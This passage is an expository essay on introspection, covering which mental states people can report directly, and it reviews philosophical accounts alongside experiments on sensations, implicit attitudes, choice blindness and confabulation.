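# Which mental states can be reported directly, and what makes a state accessible to self-report

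## What does it mean to report a mental state directly?

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own current or just-past mental states that can't be used to learn about anyone else's. It is how a person ordinarily knows that she is in pain, or that a tune is running through her head. People can report some of their mental states as soon as someone asks, can only guess at others, and can say nothing about many more. Philosophers since Descartes have argued about where these boundaries lie, and psychologists have run experiments on the question since the nineteenth century. Researchers now also study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can produce sentences about their own internal states as easily as about anything else.

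Three cases show how much people vary in what they can report directly about their own minds. A man with a headache, asked how he feels, says that his head hurts. A shopper picks one pair of stockings from a row of identical pairs and gives a reason for the choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found that a pair's place in the row strongly affected such choices, but no shopper mentioned it. A listener recognises the "b" in "bat" at once but has no idea how she did it.

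The man's answer is a direct report, which is a statement about his own state that the state itself causes and that he does not infer from his behaviour, his circumstances or a general theory. The shopper's reason looks more like an inferred report, one based on evidence an observer could also use. Anyone standing beside her could have suggested that the chosen pair seemed better made. The listener has no report to give. A phonetician could tell her how "b" differs from "p", but that knowledge comes from studying speech and applies equally to other people's hearing.

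The same words can be a direct report or an inferred one. "I'm angry" can come straight from the anger, from seeing one's own face in a mirror, or from a friend's insistence. A report can also be true without being direct. Someone who concludes that she must like Thai food because she keeps driving across town for it is probably right, but her report is still inferred.

### What counts as introspection

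The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists six conditions that philosophers have placed on introspection, three of which are widely accepted. The first is that introspection has to produce judgments about the mind. A person who judges that her arms feel crossed is introspecting, but judging that they are crossed doesn't count, because that judgment is about her arms. The second is that the judgments have to be about her own mind. The third is that they have to be about the present or the very recent past. If a man remembers thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, he can now introspect only the memory.

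Philosophers disagree about the other three, which are directness, detection and effort. Directness excludes, for example, someone who sees a car twenty feet away and infers that she must be having a visual experience. It is hard to define in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two senses. Awareness is epistemically direct if it does not rest on awareness of something else, so knowledge of last night's rain is indirect if it rests on seeing a wet pavement. Awareness is metaphysically direct if no event or process comes between it and the state. A headache report could easily be direct only in the epistemic sense, since many nerve impulses may come between the pain and the judgment. Epistemic directness is enough for a report to count as uninferred.

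The detection condition requires that the mental state exist before the judgment about it. Suppose someone says silently to herself, "I am saying to myself, 'haecceities of applesauce'", without knowing beforehand how the sentence will end. What she says is true, and no one else could know it in the way she does, but she created the state by describing it. The philosopher Gareth Evans had a more ordinary example. If a friend asks someone whether she believes there will be a third world war, she will think about world politics and hardly about herself. If she makes up her mind on the spot, her answer is true but doesn't show what she believed a minute earlier.

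The last condition is that introspection takes some effort, a special act of reflection. David Armstrong did not accept this condition. He described introspection as the brain scanning itself more or less continuously.

Defining a direct report by its cause requires directness and detection but leaves open whether effort is needed. This definition excludes some true statements. Nobody can think "I am thinking" and be wrong, and a man who says he is picturing a pink elephant can make this true by picturing one as he speaks. Excluding such statements seems reasonable, because they would be true even if the speaker could detect nothing about his own mind, so they don't help establish which states people can report.

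### From the state to the words

For the man to say that his head hurts, four things have to happen:

1. The state occurs.
2. Something in the system responds to it, so that the system goes on differently from how it would have without the state.
3. A concept classifies it, as pain or as doubt, for instance.
4. Words express the classification.

Each link can fail, and the failure can show up as silence or as a mistake.

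If the state never occurs, the person should report nothing, but the later links can still occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* retells a thought experiment by Paul Churchland about a captured spy. His interrogators briefly press a hot iron against his back nineteen times, and the twentieth time they secretly use an ice cube. Churchland thinks the spy would at first believe he was in pain. He may be right, but nobody has run the experiment, and a defender of introspection could reply that a man who expects pain that strongly does feel some for an instant.

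Armstrong's truck driver illustrates a failure at the second link. After hours on the road at night, he "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of it. He must have seen the road, or he would have left it, but on Armstrong's reading nothing in him registered the seeing. It is also possible that something did and he forgot it straight away, in which case the failure was in memory. When nothing registers a state, people often answer questions about it anyway. The shopper had not noticed any pull towards one end of the row, so when the interviewer asked for a reason, she gave a different one, which was wrong.

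The third link requires a concept. Churchland also imagines someone who loses all sense of touch in childhood and regains it fifty years later. He finds it implausible that she could sort her new sensations instantly and without error. She would have the sensations, and they would presumably startle her, but she might be able to say only that something odd was going on, or she might call an itch a pain. William James thought that everyone has to classify a state, as well as be in contact with it, in order to know it. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, cites the resulting argument that knowing any particular fact involves applying general concepts to it, and that anyone who applies a concept can misapply it.

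Bertrand Russell took the opposite view, that acquaintance with a state is already a kind of knowledge and needs no concept. The dispute matters less for reports than it might seem, because a report describes a state to another person, and Russell conceded that he might describe the objects of his awareness wrongly when telling someone else about them.

People can also lack the words to report an experience. Jesse Prinz distinguishes the rather crude categories into which people sort their experiences from the much finer knowledge they get by attending to an experience while it lasts. He argues that they can neither express nor retain this finer knowledge. Someone looking at a lawn might see a very exact shade but only be able to call it "green". It is hard to say whether that person lacks a concept of the shade or a word for it.

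In some patients, surgery has physically separated knowledge from speech. Michael Gazzaniga studied people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. He showed the instruction "laugh" only to the right half, which does not control speech in these patients, and one of them laughed. When asked why, the patient said that the researchers came and tested him every month, and added, "What a way to make a living!" He gave this explanation even though the half of his brain that produced it had never received the instruction.

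Not every report has to pass through all four links. The full chain fits "I have my doubts about this" better than it fits "ow". Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that a hurt child first cries, and that adults then teach him words to use instead. If "it hurts" works that way, the pain produces the words much as it produces a cry, without the child first detecting and classifying it. The words could still count as a direct report if they also state something about the child, but Wittgenstein's readers disagree about whether they do.

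### Two directions of privilege

Privileged access is a subject's advantage over outside observers in knowing the subject's own states. The advantage may be modest, like that of a person having her turn at a kaleidoscope, who is the one to ask about the colours but can still get them wrong. Crispin Wright makes this comparison in order to reject it, but other philosophers think it is roughly fair. Many earlier philosophers claimed a much greater advantage. According to *Introspection, psychology of* (Von Eckhardt, 2017), Descartes held that all mental states are open to introspection, that merely having one is enough to be aware of it, and that nobody can be mistaken about what he introspects.

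Descartes's second and third claims are easy to confuse, but each is the converse of the other. Infallibility means that if I judge that I am in a state, then I am in it. A state is self-intimating if I cannot be in it without judging that I am.

Alston uses a standard analysis of knowledge to distinguish infallibility precisely from the property behind self-intimation, which he calls "omniscience". On this analysis, a person knows something when she believes it, the belief is justified, and it is true. Infallibility means that the belief alone guarantees the justification and the truth, while omniscience means that the truth alone guarantees the belief and the justification. David Hume asserted both when he wrote that the mind's actions and sensations must "appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear".

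Neither infallibility nor self-intimation implies the other. A woman who makes judgments about her own mind only when she is in agony, and is always right, is infallible, yet she makes no judgment about nearly all of her mental states. A hypochondriac who judges all day that he is in pain will do so whenever he really is in pain, so his pains meet the test for self-intimation, even though he is wrong for most of the day.

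An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge counts against both infallibility and self-intimation. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him, but in fact she trusts her mother. A defender of infallibility can answer that the claim covers only judgments from introspection, whereas Kate relied on her therapist's word. That answer does not defend self-intimation, because Kate still trusts her mother without judging that she does.

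The question of access is whether a person in a mental state can judge that they are in it. Self-intimation also concerns whether a judgment follows from the state. Infallibility concerns whether the judgments a person does make are correct, so a person could have a perfect record while making almost none.

Few philosophers now think that people are automatically aware of every mental state they are in, so current versions of this view add conditions. Sydney Shoemaker, for example, claimed that a person with the right concepts will be aware of certain states, above all beliefs and desires, at least if she reflects on the matter. Accessibility is a weaker condition still, since it requires only that a person could report the state directly under suitable conditions, whether or not she is doing so now. A report is direct only if the state makes a difference to what the person says. A hypochondriac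 who would have said he was in pain anyway is therefore not reporting his pain directly, even when he happens to be right.

### What silence can mean

A person who says nothing about a state may have noticed it and kept quiet, she may have failed to notice it though she could have, or the state may be one that nobody can notice. An outside observer cannot tell these cases apart.

This problem often comes up in research on prejudice. On some speeded sorting tasks, many White respondents are slower to pair dark-skinned faces with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, but their answers to direct questions show little sign of prejudice. They may not know about the association, or they may know and prefer not to say. Psychologists have found it difficult to tell which is true, and they also disagree about whether such tasks measure an attitude at all.

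Showing that a state cannot be noticed is harder still. People asked for their mother's maiden name usually produce it at once, and when asked how they did it, they tend to say that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson mention an acquaintance who claimed he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. This case suggests that some processes are closed to introspection, as does the listener's silence about "b", which most philosophers and psychologists do attribute to such a process, but neither proves it. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their own experiments on judgment and choice did not show that people could never be accurate about the processes involved. They thought that testing this would require interrupting a process as it happened, warning people to attend to it, and coaching them in introspection,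 whereas they had asked their own questions seconds or minutes too late.

Most mental states have no accepted measure that overrides the subject's word. Doctors have no behavioural or physiological test that would entitle them to tell a patient who reports pain that she has none, and philosophers know of no practical test that would do the same for beliefs or desires. A brain scan can serve as a sign of pain only because researchers have already matched scans with what people said they felt, so checking a report against a scan partly means checking it against other reports. Alvin Goldman called this "the problem of calibration". The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel faced a similar problem when they spent a whole study examining one set of introspective reports together. At the end, Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection and Schwitzgebel was still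 sceptical.

Researchers test reports indirectly, by checking whether they predict something else that can be measured. In a 1978 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, Hamilton and Sanford showed people pairs of letters, such as MO or RP, and asked whether each pair was in alphabetical order. Participants then said how they had decided. When they reported that the answer had come automatically, they had responded fast regardless of the distance between the letters. When they reported running through a stretch of the alphabet, their response times rose with the length of the stretch they described.

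We would expect that if the reports depended on the thinking, but it is not conclusive. A participant who noticed that she had been slow could have inferred that she had gone through many letters, as could an observer with a stopwatch. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who reviewed many such studies, found that people's accounts of their thoughts while solving problems also fitted the predicted movements of their eyes. That is harder to explain as inference, since people seldom keep track of where their eyes have been.

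## How well do people report their sensations, thoughts and attitudes?

Researchers can check what people say about solving a problem against their response times and eye movements. Few other mental states offer such convenient checks, and there are almost none for pain, which is the state people feel surest about.

### Pain and simple sensations

Doctors usually measure pain by asking patients to rate it from zero to ten. They could also watch a patient's face, take his pulse or scan his brain, but they can't use these signs to overrule his rating, since they count as signs of pain only because they have matched such reports before.

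Richard Rorty argued in 1970 that incorrigibility is the mark of the mental. A judgment is incorrigible if no one else can show it to be false. Suppose a woman says, after careful thought, that she is in severe pain, although she looks calm and a scan finds none of the brain activity that usually goes with pain. On a view like Rorty's, nobody else could rationally tell her that she is mistaken. Incorrigibility is weaker than infallibility, because she might still be wrong, so it doesn't follow that reports of pain are usually right.

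According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, the known problems with pain reports concern measurement and memory. Two patients may rate similar pain differently, and a patient may not use the scale the same way each time. Patients also have trouble judging afterwards how much something hurt. Neither problem affects a patient's simple report of being in pain now.

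The first psychological laboratories, in the late nineteenth century, had more success with sensations that they could produce and vary at will. They came to agree on the "colour solid", which arranges colour experiences by hue, saturation and lightness. They agreed on the faintest stimulus that people notice, and on how much two stimuli must differ before people can tell them apart. They also agreed, at least roughly, on how a sensation grows with its stimulus. The Weber–Fechner law gives the relation as

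S = k log(I / I₀)

where S is the felt intensity, I is the physical intensity, I₀ is the faintest intensity that people notice, and k is a constant that depends on the sense. Equal ratios produce equal steps, so going from one candle to two should add as much brightness as going from ten to twenty.

Trained observers agreed about colour but never settled whether thought can occur without images, how emotions are structured, or what attention does to an experience. Training alone probably doesn't explain their agreement about colour, because we would expect it to have produced agreement on these other questions too. Their agreement still doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

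The threshold experiments may not have tested introspection at all. People usually respond the same way to "tell me if you experience a flash" and "tell me if the light flashes", and during the twentieth century psychologists increasingly used the second instruction. They also made people guess when they felt they had seen nothing. Good performance might therefore show only that people are good at detecting lights.

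In binocular rivalry experiments, an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other. Participants typically say that they see only one image at a time and that it switches every few seconds. The images stay constant, so the reported switches can't come from changes in them. Researchers have found changes in brain activity that coincide with the reported switches, though they dispute which brain areas matter and how much of the activity comes from the act of reporting. This match in timing is still good evidence that the reports depend on something happening in the person.

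### The edges of the visual field

People seem to do worse when they describe their visual experience as a whole. Daniel Dennett, Susan Blackmore and Eric Schwitzgebel have each argued that most people are badly wrong about peripheral vision. These critics hold that the area people see clearly is only one or two degrees across, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length, and that it jumps about as the eyes move, whereas people tend to think they see a broad area clearly and stably.

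Dennett suggests trying this with a playing card. Someone who stares straight ahead and slowly brings an unseen card in from the side will probably be surprised by how close to the centre of her vision it has to come before she can name it.

The card demonstration tests only what people can identify at the edges of their vision, so critics of introspection need a further step to draw conclusions about how things look there. Still, it would be odd for the card to look perfectly clear to someone who could not say whether it was red or black.

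A more promising reply is that the mistaken belief doesn't come from introspection. A reader who thinks the whole page looks sharp has generalised from many glances, because each word looked sharp when she checked it. When she holds her gaze still and attends to the edges, she discovers her mistake by introspecting. This reply defends the reliability of careful reports about a particular moment, but it concedes that people can go through life with a false belief about their experience that they could have corrected by paying attention.

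Other disputes about experience can't be settled by a test like the one with the playing card. People disagree about whether they feel their feet in their shoes all day or only when they think about them. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking has a feel of its own, apart from the images and emotions that come with it. Schwitzgebel takes such disagreements as a sign that somebody is introspecting badly. Jakob Hohwy replied in 2011 that experience itself may vary a lot between people and from one occasion to the next, so both sides could be right about themselves. Nobody has a test that would decide between these two explanations. Variation is a weaker explanation for disagreements about peripheral vision, because most people's eyes have similar limits.

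### Thoughts caught by a beeper

Russell Hurlburt began developing Descriptive Experience Sampling in the early 1970s to keep people from generalising about their inner lives. A participant goes about her day wearing an earpiece that beeps at random, typically six times. At each beep she notes whatever was in her experience just before it. Within a day, an interviewer spends up to an hour going through the notes with her. They usually repeat this for about six days and discard the first day as practice.

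The interviewer asks what, if anything, was in the participant's experience at the moment of the beep, because asking "What were you thinking?" would suggest that she must have been thinking something. The method also includes the interruption, warning and coaching that Nisbett and Wilson had said a proper test of introspection would need.

Participants often find that they were wrong about themselves. A man called Donald described his inner life as mostly anxiety, but many of his samples contained anger at his children, which he denied until he saw the samples. Many others discover that they have thoughts with a definite content but no words or images. One woman, Abigail, was wondering at the beep whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, without any words or images that expressed the question.

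The method also finds large differences between people. In a study that took ten samples from each of 30 students, nine never reported attending to a sensory quality such as a colour or a chill, while one did so in every sample. Five reported no feelings, and another reported feelings in nine of the ten samples.

When Donald's general account conflicts with his samples, at least one of them is wrong. The samples look more trustworthy because they rely less on memory, but they need independent support. Two researchers separately interviewed the same participants and classified their experiences in much the same way. This agreement rules out some interviewer errors, though a participant could have told both researchers the same mistaken story.

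A participant called Fran said that her mental images had no foreground or background. Hurlburt was surprised, and to check this he showed her the well-known drawing that most people see either as a vase or as two faces. Fran said that she saw both at once, with no alternation. This fits her earlier report, but it is also a self-report. Brain scans depend less on the participant's word. When people in a scanner reported inner speech at the beep, researchers found activity in areas that normally process speech, including one in the left frontal lobe. Few checks of this kind have been done so far, and they are better evidence of whether someone was talking to herself than of what she was saying.

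Interruptions also reveal thoughts that people would otherwise have missed. In experiments on mind-wandering, people press a key whenever they notice that their attention has drifted, and the experimenter also stops them at random to ask whether it has. These random checks find episodes for which people had not pressed the key. Jonathan Smallwood and Jonathan Schooler concluded in a 2006 review that people are not especially good at detecting when their minds have wandered.

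When asked, the same people can usually say what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were accessible but not self-intimating. The experiments rely on the answers to the random questions being right, since the experimenter has no other way of knowing what a reader was thinking about.

Young children make much larger mistakes. John Flavell, Frances Green and Eleanor Flavell found in 1995 that children were often badly wrong about what they had just been thinking, and even about what they were thinking at that moment. In one task, the experimenters had five-year-olds silently work out which room at home held their toothbrush. Many then denied having thought about anything, though they could not have worked out the answer without some thinking. They may have noticed nothing, or noticed something but not yet had a concept of thinking that covered anything so brief and quiet.

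### Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test

Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's accounts of their reasons, but thought people could know their own attitudes with "near certainty". Survey researchers mostly assume this is true. Checking it requires a measure of attitudes that does not depend on what people say, and psychologists have tried several. In 1966 Donald Campbell and colleagues recorded where Black and White students chose to sit in classrooms. Later researchers measured small facial muscle movements, or activity in a part of the brain associated with negative emotion.

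The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which times how quickly people sort words and pictures. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, used a version about baked goods. In one block of 40 trials, participants pressed one key for bread and pleasant words, and another for croissants and unpleasant words. A second block reversed the pairing. Someone who sorts faster when croissants share a key with pleasant words scores in favour of croissants. The score, D, is the difference between their average times in the two blocks, divided by the standard deviation of their response times. By convention, a D between −0.15 and 0.15 counts as little or no preference.

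The test therefore measures how much more easily someone makes one pairing than the other. Calling the result an attitude requires a further assumption. Tamar Gendler argues that such tests pick up something more automatic than belief, which she calls "alief". Keith Payne and colleagues think the tests capture how readily ideas from the surrounding culture come to mind in a given situation. If either is right, a person who can't report her score may still know what she believes.

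The test is also only moderately reliable, so one person's score on one day is a rough guide at best. Internal consistency, the extent to which the parts of a test agree with one another, ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 (out of a maximum of 1) for the ten short IATs that Goedderz and Hahn compared. Critics have found that people's scores change considerably from one occasion to the next, predict behaviour poorly, and correlate weakly with other measures of racism.

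The idea that implicit attitudes are unconscious is older than the IAT. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined them in 1995 as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*). When IAT scores correlated only weakly with what people said about the same groups, at around 0.2 to 0.3, many psychologists took this as confirmation that the test reveals something unconscious.

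A low correlation between self-reported attitudes and indirect tests is weak evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes. People may hide a prejudice they know about, and an unreliable test correlates less with any other measure. The two measures may also ask about different things. For example, a woman who notices her unease at a stranger, and thinks it unfair, may leave it out when asked her opinion of his group. Greenwald and Lai (2019), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, still wrote that people "may lack awareness" of the attitudes that guide their judgments. Gawronski and Corneille (2024) reviewed the evidence for such claims in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* and found it "surprisingly scarce".

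### Predicting one's own score

Adam Hahn and colleagues tested the claim in 2014 by asking people to predict their scores on five IATs before taking them. The tests compared Black, Asian and Latino people with White people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. Before participants made their predictions, the researchers explained that the tests would record spontaneous reactions, which might differ from considered opinions. For each participant, the correlation between the five predictions and the five scores was typically about 0.65.

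*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications, all run or closely supervised by the original author. The average correlation between predicted and measured implicit attitudes was 0.56, with 0.61 in laboratories but only 0.37 online. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) found that people also made accurate predictions for gender stereotypes. *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) found accurate predictions for two other implicit measures.

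These results are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can report such attitudes. But participants might have predicted their scores without introspection, because everyone knows which groups people tend to favour. Goedderz and Hahn chose baked goods to reduce this problem, since tastes in pastry vary more than reactions to social groups. They also tested how well each participant's scores could be predicted from the predictions of another participant, picked at random. In a statistical model with only the other person's predictions, these had a weight of 0.42 for social groups and 0.20 for baked goods, so even tastes in pastry are partly shared. When the model included both people's predictions, the participant's own had a weight of 0.43 for social groups and 0.39 for baked goods, while the other person's had weights of 0.22 and 0.06. Knowing what people generally like therefore helps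 somewhat, even with baked goods, but it can't account for how well participants predicted their own scores.

Participants were much worse at judging how strong their reactions were compared with other people's. Across participants, predictions correlated with test scores at only 0.39 for baked goods and 0.21 for social groups. The test's unreliability can't explain these low correlations, because scores from a test with an internal consistency of 0.65 could still correlate with predictions at up to about 0.8, the square root of 0.65. Goedderz and Hahn attribute the low correlations to how participants used the labels on the prediction scale. Participants used the whole scale for baked goods, but rarely went beyond "slightly more positive" for social groups, even when their test scores were just as extreme.

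A person can know that she reacts less warmly to one group than to another and still be surprised when a test classifies her preference as strong. The error arises when she has to put the strength of her preference into words. Hahn and Goedderz, in *Trait-unconsciousness, State-unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluations*, reject the idea that these reactions are always inaccessible, but allow that people may be unaware of them at particular times, much as a reader may not notice that her mind has wandered.

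Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) suspected that people infer their scores on tests of implicit attitudes from their explicit attitudes. Someone who knows that he likes croissants, for example, can work out that he will probably favour them on a test. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, they therefore created new attitudes in the laboratory and arranged for the implicit and explicit ones to move in opposite directions, so that anyone who predicted their score from their stated opinion would get it backwards. In four studies with 4,448 participants, predictions were either unrelated to the scores or accurate only for people whose implicit and explicit attitudes happened to agree.

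*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* describes eight such experiments with 6,794 participants. The manipulation shifted explicit evaluations by 0.59 on a standardised scale and implicit ones by 0.22 in the opposite direction. Predictions shifted by 0.37 in the same direction as explicit evaluations. The relationship between predictions and implicit scores was 0.35 among participants whose two evaluations agreed and 0.06 among those whose evaluations conflicted.

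This is the most direct test so far, and its result is evidence against introspection. However, the new implicit reactions were weak, and a faint reaction acquired in a laboratory may be harder to notice than a lifelong one. Measurement error could also account for part of the drop to 0.06, since an unreliable test will put some people in the conflicting group by chance.

Goedderz and Hahn found evidence for the opposing view. Their participants had rated how much they liked each baked good, but these ratings did not help predict the IAT scores once the researchers accounted for participants' own predictions. So the participants were not simply repeating their ratings when they made their predictions. But a rating out of seven leaves out much of what people know about their own tastes, including what they usually buy. People can clearly predict these scores, but we still don't know whether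 they do so by noticing a reaction, which would make the prediction a direct report.

### Where the evidence is strongest

Accuracy is easiest to establish where an experimenter controls the stimulus, or can measure something that the report ought to predict. Ranked by the strength of the evidence that people report them accurately, the states come out roughly as follows:

1. Simple sensations, and switches in what someone sees while the stimulus stays the same.
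2. Conscious thoughts during a task, followed by thoughts just before a beep, for which there are fewer independent checks.
3. The pattern of one's own spontaneous likes and dislikes. The predictions are accurate, but they may be inferred. Reports of how strong these reactions are, compared with other people's, are poor.
4. Pain, pleasure and considered attitudes. Their reliability is unknown, because researchers have no independent measure that they trust more than the report.
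5. The clarity of peripheral vision, the general character of one's inner life, and the onset of mind-wandering. Here there is positive evidence of error, at least when people answer offhand or have to notice without a prompt.

Reports about the feeling of feet in shoes and the feel of thinking belong with reports of pain in the unknown group, although people disagree far more about the first two. Pain ranks below a preference for croissants only because there is a test to compare reports of the preference with, so the ranking gives no reason to think that people are worse at reporting pain.

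## Why can people often say what they chose but not why?

A shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings for its knit is claiming both that she liked the knit and that liking it made her choose that pair. She may know that she liked it as easily as she knows what she is looking at. But to learn whether one thing caused another, people normally compare what happens with and without the supposed cause, and the shopper can't do that with a single choice.

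Nisbett and Wilson argued that people know the products of their thinking but have no direct access to the processes that lead to them. The products include sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans, along with whatever a person is attending to at the time. When people are asked how they reached a judgment, they work out what would plausibly lead someone to it and give that as their answer, instead of looking back at the process. This may feel to them just like introspection.

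### What people leave out of their reasons

The stockings experiment was partly an accident, since the researchers had been trying to influence shoppers with smells. They pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or the interviewer was mad.

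In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

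When Nisbett and Wilson asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. To check whether these students really knew, they divided the number of people who reported an influence on each expected answer by the estimated number whom the pairs had influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244%. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the estimated number influenced.

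People also reported influences that did not exist. Students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. In another study, students watched an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, mannerisms and appearance, which were much the same in both versions. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him, but the dislike had come first.

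Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They also admitted that a participant's stated reason might be true but incomplete. On average, half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the word pairs, and for them "my mother uses it" may have been a good explanation.

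### Participants and outside observers

If people explain their judgments by asking what is plausible, then outsiders who ask themselves the same thing should come up with the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They asked women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details independently:

- whether the file described her as attractive
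- whether it described her academic record as superb
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her.

The women rated the applicant in four ways and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her. The researchers measured the true effect of a detail by comparing the average ratings of women who had read it with those of women who had not.

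| Rating of the applicant | Correlation between participants' and observers' accounts | Correlation between participants' accounts and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants accurately reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but were very inaccurate about their other ratings. The observers' accuracy followed the same pattern. Their predictions for intelligence correlated with the true effects at 0.98, slightly better than the participants' own reports. Most people have a sound theory of what makes someone seem intelligent, so the observers could predict these effects from that theory alone.

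The comparison between participants' reports and observers' predictions matters more than the participants' errors, because participants could have been wrong through forgetting or inattention, and right through either introspection or common sense. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the predictions of observers who have a general description of the situation. Even the reports about intelligence do not meet this standard.

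They did allow the participant one small advantage over an outsider. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably just consulted a general theory of why people enjoy parties, but he can also check that his worst enemies weren't among the guests.

Shared mistakes are better evidence than agreement alone that two people are using the same method. If I look out of the window and a friend checks the forecast, we may both conclude that it is raining, even though our methods differ. Participants and observers made the same mistakes about three of the four ratings, which I would not expect, without some special reason, if the participants were looking into their own minds.

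However, each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, and averages can hide a lot of self-knowledge. Suppose half the women liked the applicant more for spilling the coffee and half liked her less, and each reported her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be close to zero, and the correlation would not reflect how well the women knew themselves. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the original statistics were unsuitable, and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own processes.

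The question was also hard to answer because no participant read the file both with and without the coffee. To say how much the coffee mattered, each participant had to guess how she would have reacted to a file she never saw. Adair and Spinner (1981) argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that the results could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenter wanted to hear, and that the similarity between participants and observers was a confounded test of access.

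### Explaining a choice one did not make

The experiments described so far compare groups, so they show that position influenced shoppers in general but can't identify any particular shopper whose reason was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to identify individuals who gave false reasons.

In one experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked for the reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, however, he had hidden a second card behind each photograph so that he could hand over the rejected face instead.

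Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even when the researchers included switches that people said they had noticed when questioned afterwards. Participants did no better when the two faces were very different. They did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked, but still missed most of the switches.

These participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. A man who had picked a blonde woman might say he had chosen her for her dark hair, which can't have been his reason. A sincere account that is false or has no basis is called a confabulation. Other participants gave their original reasons by mistake, saying for instance that they had liked a woman's smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Many answers were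 too general to fit one face better than the other.

Johansson and colleagues asked independent raters to compare these explanations with people's explanations of their real choices. The raters found no difference between the two in emotion, detail or confidence. The researchers suggest that, on a radical reading, this casts doubt on the ordinary explanations too. Confabulation would then be the norm, and the claim that a report is truthful would need defending.

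I think that goes too far, because a false explanation can sound like a true one without being produced by the same process. The participant was holding a photograph and answering a question that assumed he had chosen it, so he may simply have described what he found attractive in the face. The results show that people keep a poor record of what they chose and will invent a reason without noticing. They may still have had access to their reasons while they were choosing, and the people who mentioned the missing smile evidently remembered something.

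The effect extends beyond faces. Hall and colleagues (2010) let people choose between two tastes or two smells, secretly swapped the contents of the containers, and asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the options were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Gazzaniga's split-brain patients, including the one who made up a reason for laughing, show a more extreme form of the same readiness to explain. In a better-known case, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, and asked him to pick matching pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean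 out the chicken shed.

The left half of his brain, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow, so it made up a story from the shovel and the chicken. He didn't say he was guessing. These cases show that a person can fluently and sincerely explain a choice without any access to its cause. They can't show how often people with intact brains do this, because surgery had cut the route that normally carries this information. The philosopher Peter Carruthers nevertheless draws on confabulation to argue that people always learn about their own thoughts by interpreting themselves.

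### Thinking aloud

In all of these experiments, researchers ask people to explain something that is already over. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that this is the wrong way to collect reports. They held that people can accurately report whatever passes through short-term memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently attending to. The best method is therefore to have people say their thoughts aloud as they work. The next best is to ask straight after a short task, when much of the information is still in that store. Asking people *why* they did something invites them to add theories of their own.

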